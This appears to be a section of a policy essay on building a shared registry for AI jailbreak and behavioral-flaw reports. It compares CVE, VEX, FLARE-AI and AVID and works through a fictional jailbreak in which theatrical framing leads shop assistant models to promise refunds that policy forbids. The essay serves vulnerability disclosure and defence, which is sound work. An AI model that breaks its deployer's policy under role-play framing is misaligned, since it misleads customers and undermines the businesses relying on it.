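A jailbreak can keep its name while its severity, its success rate, the systems it works on and the best explanation of its cause change. So a registry could give separate identifiers to the technique, the failure behavior and a private set of test prompts, rather than use one unit for every purpose. A record could link these identifiers and list the affected deployed systems.

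### Links in software records

Vulnerability records for ordinary software already work roughly like this. A CVE record normally links a flaw to a weakness type and to products that have or may have the flaw. Under the CVE Program's current rules, an authority should change a product's "unknown" status to "affected" or "unaffected" within a reasonable time, but may leave it as "unknown" permanently if nobody has investigated.

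A company that bought a program containing a vulnerable library needs more than this, because the program may never run the faulty part. The program's maker can explain that in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable declaration of how one vulnerability affects particular products. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. A statement can cover several products only if they all have the same status. It needs an issue date, an update date and a named author, who can be the supplier or a third party.

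Much of VEX suits language models. A VEX statement can identify a product by version, hash or range of dates. It can also list a component as affected but the product containing it as not affected, which might describe a shop that uses vendor A's model but checks every reply for forbidden refund promises. VEX also has no default status, so a vendor's silence doesn't mean "not affected".

The statuses themselves fit less well. An author who chooses "not affected" has to explain why or pick one of five justifications: the component is missing, the vulnerable code is missing, the product never runs that code, an attacker can't control it, or built-in protections stop the attack. CISA requires such protections to "completely prevent exploitation" by known methods, so the shop's reply checker doesn't qualify if it misses one forbidden promise in 500. DeepSeek, which told CERT/CC it was not affected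 by a jailbreak that worked on its service, couldn't have used any of the five. "Fixed" means only that the product contains a fix, and it requires no test.

*LLM-VEX*, a project description from Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, proposes adding records for language models to VEX because current frameworks don't capture these models' particular risks.

### What FLARE-AI collects

Reports of AI flaws often lack the details that a linked record needs. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that most ask only for a model's name or leave further details to free text. Developers told them this isn't enough to fix a flaw. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people access it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Developers want to know the model, the version, how the reporter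 accessed it and where the reporter was, since laws differ by location.

FLARE-AI requires six pieces of information and accepts up to 30. The optional ones include statistical results and steps for reproducing the flaw. FLARE-AI produces a file that other organizations' software can read, either in JSON, a common text format for data, or in JSON-LD, which adds standard labels and links that let a program get from, for instance, a model's name to its developer's page.

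In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues give a sample report about someone who extracted part of a model's weights. The report has its own random identifier but no field for one that other reports of the same flaw could share. The version field contains only the product name "GPT-3.5-Turbo", and the prevalence field contains the word "uncommon" but no success rate.

If the first person to report the refund play sent one FLARE-AI report to both vendors, the two copies would have the same identifier, so the vendors could tell they had the same report. The second person's report would have a different identifier. FLARE-AI stores no reports by default, so it couldn't compare the two reports and link them.

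The people Longpre and colleagues consulted anticipated this problem. Security researchers warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested checking reports for similar meanings. Coordinators wanted a field showing whether the reporter had already sent the flaw elsewhere. Academic researchers were unsure whether to select each affected model individually. The published list of major design changes includes neither the similarity check nor the field for earlier reports.

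A good reason not to store reports is that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. But FLARE-AI could help with duplicates without storing anything. A separate public registry could hold flaw numbers and general descriptions, and the form could ask the reporter to look for a match. Recipients would have to treat the match as a suggestion, since a customer who searched for "refund" might easily pick the wrong record.

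FLARE-AI can also convert reports for other organizations' systems, including VEX. Longpre and colleagues list the statuses "exploited", "investigating" and "remediated" for this conversion, which differ from CISA's four. "Exploited" describes what attackers have done, so it can't be translated into a statement about whether a given product is affected.

### Reports and vulnerabilities in AVID

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, numbers reports and vulnerabilities separately. Its *Database* page defines a report as one concrete occurrence with supporting evidence, and a vulnerability as a recurring failure mode. Its documentation gives the example of AVID-2022-V001, gender bias in an early language model called bert-base-uncased. Two reports, AVID-2022-R0001 and AVID-2022-R0002, measure this bias in different settings with different data. Both can be evidence of the same vulnerability without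 being duplicates.

AVID's *Base Classes* page sorts reports into four types by how quantitative the evidence is. An "issue" is based on one sample or a handful, so each of the three refund reports would count as an issue. A 200-try test of the shop's assistant would count as a "measurement". This sorting is sensible because it lets AVID accept a single bad reply without treating it as proof of a rate.

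The upper level has proved more difficult. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports but no new vulnerabilities for the time being, because people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Users can still map a report to several classifications at once, including ATLAS techniques. But they may have to read two of the new reports to decide whether both describe the same failure.

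### A complete record for the refund play

The record below is an illustration, not an existing standard. The shops, dates and additional test results are fictional. The identifiers contain "1900" because the CVE Program sets aside numbers beginning with CVE-1900 for examples.

A linked record still needs a main number, which here stands for one failure behavior caused by one technique. The behavior and the technique also have their own identifiers, so that other records can refer to them.

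| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main number | FLAW-1900-1 |
| Failure behavior | BEHAVIOR-1900-1: promises a refund that the shop's written policy forbids |
| Technique | TECHNIQUE-1900-1: presents the request as part of a play or other performance |
| Reports | Stage play and rehearsal (first shop), radio drama (second shop) |
| Policy broken | Both shops forbid refunds on sale items |
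| Private test prompts | TEST-1900-1: ten theatrical requests, ten plain requests, and ten requests from customers entitled to a refund |
| Procedure | 20 tries per prompt, each in a new conversation on the shop's website; a person reads every reply |
| What counts as a failure | Any promise of a forbidden refund, including one made in character |
| Cause | Unknown |

The results go in a separate table, with a new row for each test. Ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

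| System | Test date | Forbidden promises, theatrical requests | Forbidden promises, plain requests | Valid refunds granted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shop, vendor A's model | September 4, 2026 | 12 of 200 (3.5–10.2%) | 0 of 200 | 197 of 200 | Affected |
| Second shop, vendor B's model | September 5, 2026 | 3 of 200 (0.5–4.3%) | 0 of 200 | 198 of 200 | Affected |
| First shop, same product name | September 11, 2026 | 0 of 200 (below 1.5%) | 0 of 200 | 196 of 200 | Under investigation |

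Neither vendor gave a dated snapshot name, so the registry identifies each system by the website, the product name and the date. Old rows stay in the table, so a customer who received a forbidden promise on September 3 can see that the assistant was making such promises at the time, even if it no longer does.

As with VEX, the registry can keep vendor B's "cannot reproduce" statement alongside the independent result, with the author and number of tries for each. A reader can then see that the two don't conflict.

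### Merging and splitting

A new report joins a record if the reply fits the definition of the behavior and the prompt fits the definition of the technique. The stage play, the rehearsal and the radio drama all fit, so the three reports share FLAW-1900-1. The reviewer compares each report with the written definitions, not with earlier reports, so a chain of small rewordings can't bring an unrelated report into the record. Two reviewers could still disagree about borderline cases, such as whether it counts as theater when a customer asks the assistant to pretend to be a generous clerk without mentioning a performance.

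Suppose another registrar had opened a separate record for radio dramas before noticing this one. The two records should merge if their definitions cover the same replies and the same kinds of prompt. Under the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, last updated in 2018, the most widely used number survives. If usage is about equal, the vendor's number takes priority over a coordinator's, and a coordinator's over a researcher's. The next tie-breakers are the number that has been public longest and then the lowest number. The other record then points to the surviving one. If there is too little evidence to decide whether to merge them, both records can have a note that they may describe the same flaw.

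A registry that merges records too readily can split them later, but it needs a strict test for splitting. Suppose vendor A blocks only the exact wording of the stage-play request. The radio drama still works, so vendor A could ask for two records and immediately close one. To prevent this, the registry should require a difference that also appears with new wordings, which a patch for one exact text wouldn't produce. It could write ten new stage-play requests and ten new radio-drama requests and send each 20 times. If the stage plays produced no failures and the radio dramas produced 12, the case for a split would be good.

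After a split, the original number stays with the better-known half and the other half gets a new one, as in the older CVE procedure. The registry can reassign reports easily if it has kept the prompts. Test results are harder to divide. Vendor B's three failures in 200 tries might become three in 100 for stage plays and none in 100 for radio dramas, which is too little data to conclude much about either. The registry should save the result for each wording and mark vendor B as under investigation on both records until someone runs a larger test.

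The old help page that still offered refunds on sale items would get its own record. That record would list the same behavior identifier as FLAW-1900-1, but the model can make a promise based on the page without a theatrical request. The shop could update the page and close that record while FLAW-1900-1 stayed open, and anyone who looked up the behavior would find both records.

### The second vendor

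Vendors A and B share the main number because the behavior and the technique are the same. The CVE rules would normally give them separate numbers, since nobody knows whether their models share a cause. In a linked record, a shared number does not imply a shared cause. Vendor B can use it to find vendor A's report and test procedure. Each system has its own status, much as CERT/CC used suffixes to track vendors' responses to two techniques separately.

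A third vendor that nobody has tested gets no row. Its customers can't conclude that they are safe, but they can ask someone to run TEST-1900-1 on the assistant they use. This defined test is probably the most useful thing a linked record adds to a technique identifier, which on its own gives customers only a warning.

The number could still mislead people. If FLAW-1900-1 became well known, reporters would quote it without the failure rates, and customers might assume that every affected assistant was about equally bad, even though model A failed four times as often as model B in the tests. People already treat CVE numbers this way, which is tolerable for ordinary software because a given version usually either has the bug or doesn't.

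### Closing, reopening and the silent update

The main record stays open because someone may always find another system on which the technique works, but an individual system's status can change to "fixed". A reasonable rule for that change would require an independent test with new theatrical wordings. The test would have to show that the upper bound on the failure rate is below an agreed limit, and that the system still grants about as many valid refunds as before. If the limit is 0.1%, the test needs about 3,000 tries without a failure.

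Vendor A's silent update doesn't meet this standard, because the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% and the September 11 test reused the ten wordings from the first test. The 200 clean tries on September 11 are still strong evidence that something changed. If the failure rate had stayed the same, the chance of all 12 failures falling in the first test would be about 1 in 5,000. The assistant also still grants valid refunds, so it hasn't simply stopped discussing refunds. The right status is "under investigation", with a note that the change happened between September 4 and September 11.

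If vendor A later passes the full test, the status becomes "fixed" for the system as tested. A confirmed new failure, or any sign that the vendor has changed the system, should move the status back to "under investigation", and the registry would then test again. One failure isn't enough to mark the system as affected, because an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, which is within the limit, will sometimes fail. Seven failures in 3,000 tries would be enough, since a system exactly at 0.1% would produce at least that many only about 3% of the time. If the result is in between, the status stays as it is until there is more data.

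A vendor could cheat by running the test repeatedly in private and submitting only the best result. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tries without a failure, so 14 runs of the test would give it a better than even chance of passing at least once. The registry therefore has to count every try on a given version. The necessary total rises to about 4,700 tries if there is one failure and about 6,300 if there are two, and the vendor has to commit to a total before it sees the results.

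### What the links cost

The test above needs 600 replies for each system, so a registry that tested 25 systems for each of 1,000 flaws would need 15 million replies. Generating them might be affordable, but a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 20 years of full-time work to read them all. Automated judges would have to do most of the reading, and they would make some errors. Closing tests and retests after updates would require more replies.

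The registry would have to leave most combinations untested. It could start with the systems that appear in reports and add others when a vendor or a large customer asks. The CVE Program tells its authorities to weigh the effort of updating a record against the record's age and the value of the new information. For the refund play, this might mean one retest after a major update and none after a minor one. An agent that can delete customer records would need more retests.

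Deciding where each report belongs takes time too, and the people who do this for ordinary software are already struggling. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, some participants described at least a tenfold increase in reports. Triage, which included checking for duplicates, was the main bottleneck, according to a summary of their comments. A linked record requires at least two decisions for each report, one about the behavior and one about the technique, while a simple list of prompts requires none.

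AI tools can reduce the work but probably can't make the final decisions yet. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the forum that language models are better at recognizing vulnerable code than at choosing the right CWE entry for it. They often find the correct family of weaknesses but pick the wrong entry within it. A registry could use a model to suggest five possible records for a new report and have a person choose.

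Product names would also cause problems. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended that software makers use package URLs, standard addresses for software packages, to connect a flaw in a library to the products that include it. An open-weight model could have such an address because people download it. The coat shop's assistant has no equivalent, and the shop may not want to reveal which model the assistant runs on. Without that information, nobody outside the shop can connect its row to vendor A.

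Some participants at the forum supported better links in general. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys wanted CVE information to show how vulnerabilities combine into a single attack. But participants pointed out that record formats are hard to change quickly, and they reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the program.

### Keeping the test prompts private

The record names the test set, but the prompts stay private. This protects the closing test as well as the public, because a vendor that had the prompts could train its model to refuse them. Vendor A still needs some examples to reproduce the flaw, so the registry could give it five of the ten theatrical wordings and hold back the rest.

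Held-back prompts work only once for a hosted model, because the registry has to send them to vendor A's service to run the test, and they may end up in the vendor's logs. The registry would need either new wordings for each closing test or a binding promise that the vendor won't train on test traffic. New wordings are safer but make results harder to compare, since they may be easier or harder to refuse than the old ones. Using both old and new prompts would help, because the old ones show whether the system has changed and the new ones show whether the fix extends beyond them. With an open-weight model, the registry can keep the prompts private by running the weights on its own computers.

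Existing secrecy agreements are a bigger obstacle to sharing records between vendors. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, describe the bug bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and similar weapons. Participants must sign agreements not to disclose their findings without consent, and it is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models is allowed to tell the second company. If not, the second company's row stays empty even though the researcher knows what belongs there. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks is less restrictive, since researchers can submit without such an agreement and report the same jailbreak to other vendors.

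Since August 2026, the CVE Program's rules have required an authority to offer a way to request a number without agreeing to terms that restrict assigning numbers or publishing records. If an authority doesn't, it loses its right to decide first, and the requester can go to another authority. A registry of behavioral flaws could adopt a similar remedy by letting a vendor comment before publication only if the vendor's reporting channel allowed the researcher to inform the registry and other affected vendors.

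### Why vendors might not cooperate

Suppliers don't have to issue VEX statements, even for ordinary software. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) calls issuing one "a business decision for most suppliers". Vendors of language models have reasons not to issue them. Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that companies like to advertise how well their models resist attack, and so have a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity. They also cite a warning by legal scholars that a written record of known risks could help someone who later sues the company for negligence.

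A developer may not respond to a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email had screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon.

A linked record doesn't depend entirely on vendors, because outsiders can run the tests and sign the results. If a vendor doesn't answer the registry, the registry can publish that fact and the date it made contact. Without the vendor's help, however, it can't get the cause of the flaw, the date of a silent update or the exact model version. The resulting record will therefore be fairly good for warning users but poor for explaining fixes.

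Openness could also make a vendor look bad. A vendor that invites testing will collect more "affected" rows than one that ignores inquiries, and careless readers will judge both by the number of rows. Publishing the number of flaws tested for each system would help, since 12 affected results out of 300 tests is a much better record than 3 out of 5.

### Who runs the registry

The CVE Program isn't an obvious place for such records. Many behavioral flaws don't affect security. Under a clause the program clarified in August 2026, bypassing "inherently imperfect" detection also shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability, and a jailbreak that gets past a safety classifier closely resembles such a bypass.

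Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would create a central process for receiving jailbreak reports. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends a standing process run by two US government agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies would reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models across the industry, judge the attack's severity and authorize public disclosure. This would fill in many rows of a linked record at public expense, and testers with government backing might get more cooperation from American vendors than a volunteer project would. But the NSA also spies on foreign computer systems, so a researcher in Europe or a vendor in China might hesitate to send it a working jailbreak. The officials who approve publication would also work for a government that may want to restrict the model,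 as it did with Fable 5.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper prefer an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a standard method, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would get a limited period to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also pay rewards from a fund that developers contribute to. This would give it a steadier income than AVID or the LVE project had, but also a reason to avoid displeasing the companies that fund it.

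Neither proposal includes a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. CNAS would need one to say what counts as a variant. The clearinghouse would publish how often jailbreaks occur in each model and how long developers take to fix them, and both figures depend on which jailbreaks are counted as the same.

Whoever runs the registry needs to control the definitions, the identifier numbers, and the rules for merging and splitting, because those have to be the same for everyone, but can leave other decisions to others. Any competent tester can supply a success rate if the procedure is public and the registry can check a sample of the replies. Vendors and shops can state their own policies. When a vendor objects, the registry can use the CVE Program's "disputed" tag, which keeps the record and adds an explanation of the disagreement. For example, Vendor A might argue that a promise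 made by a character in a play isn't a promise by the shop. A customer who read that would at least know not to rely on the promise and send back the coat.
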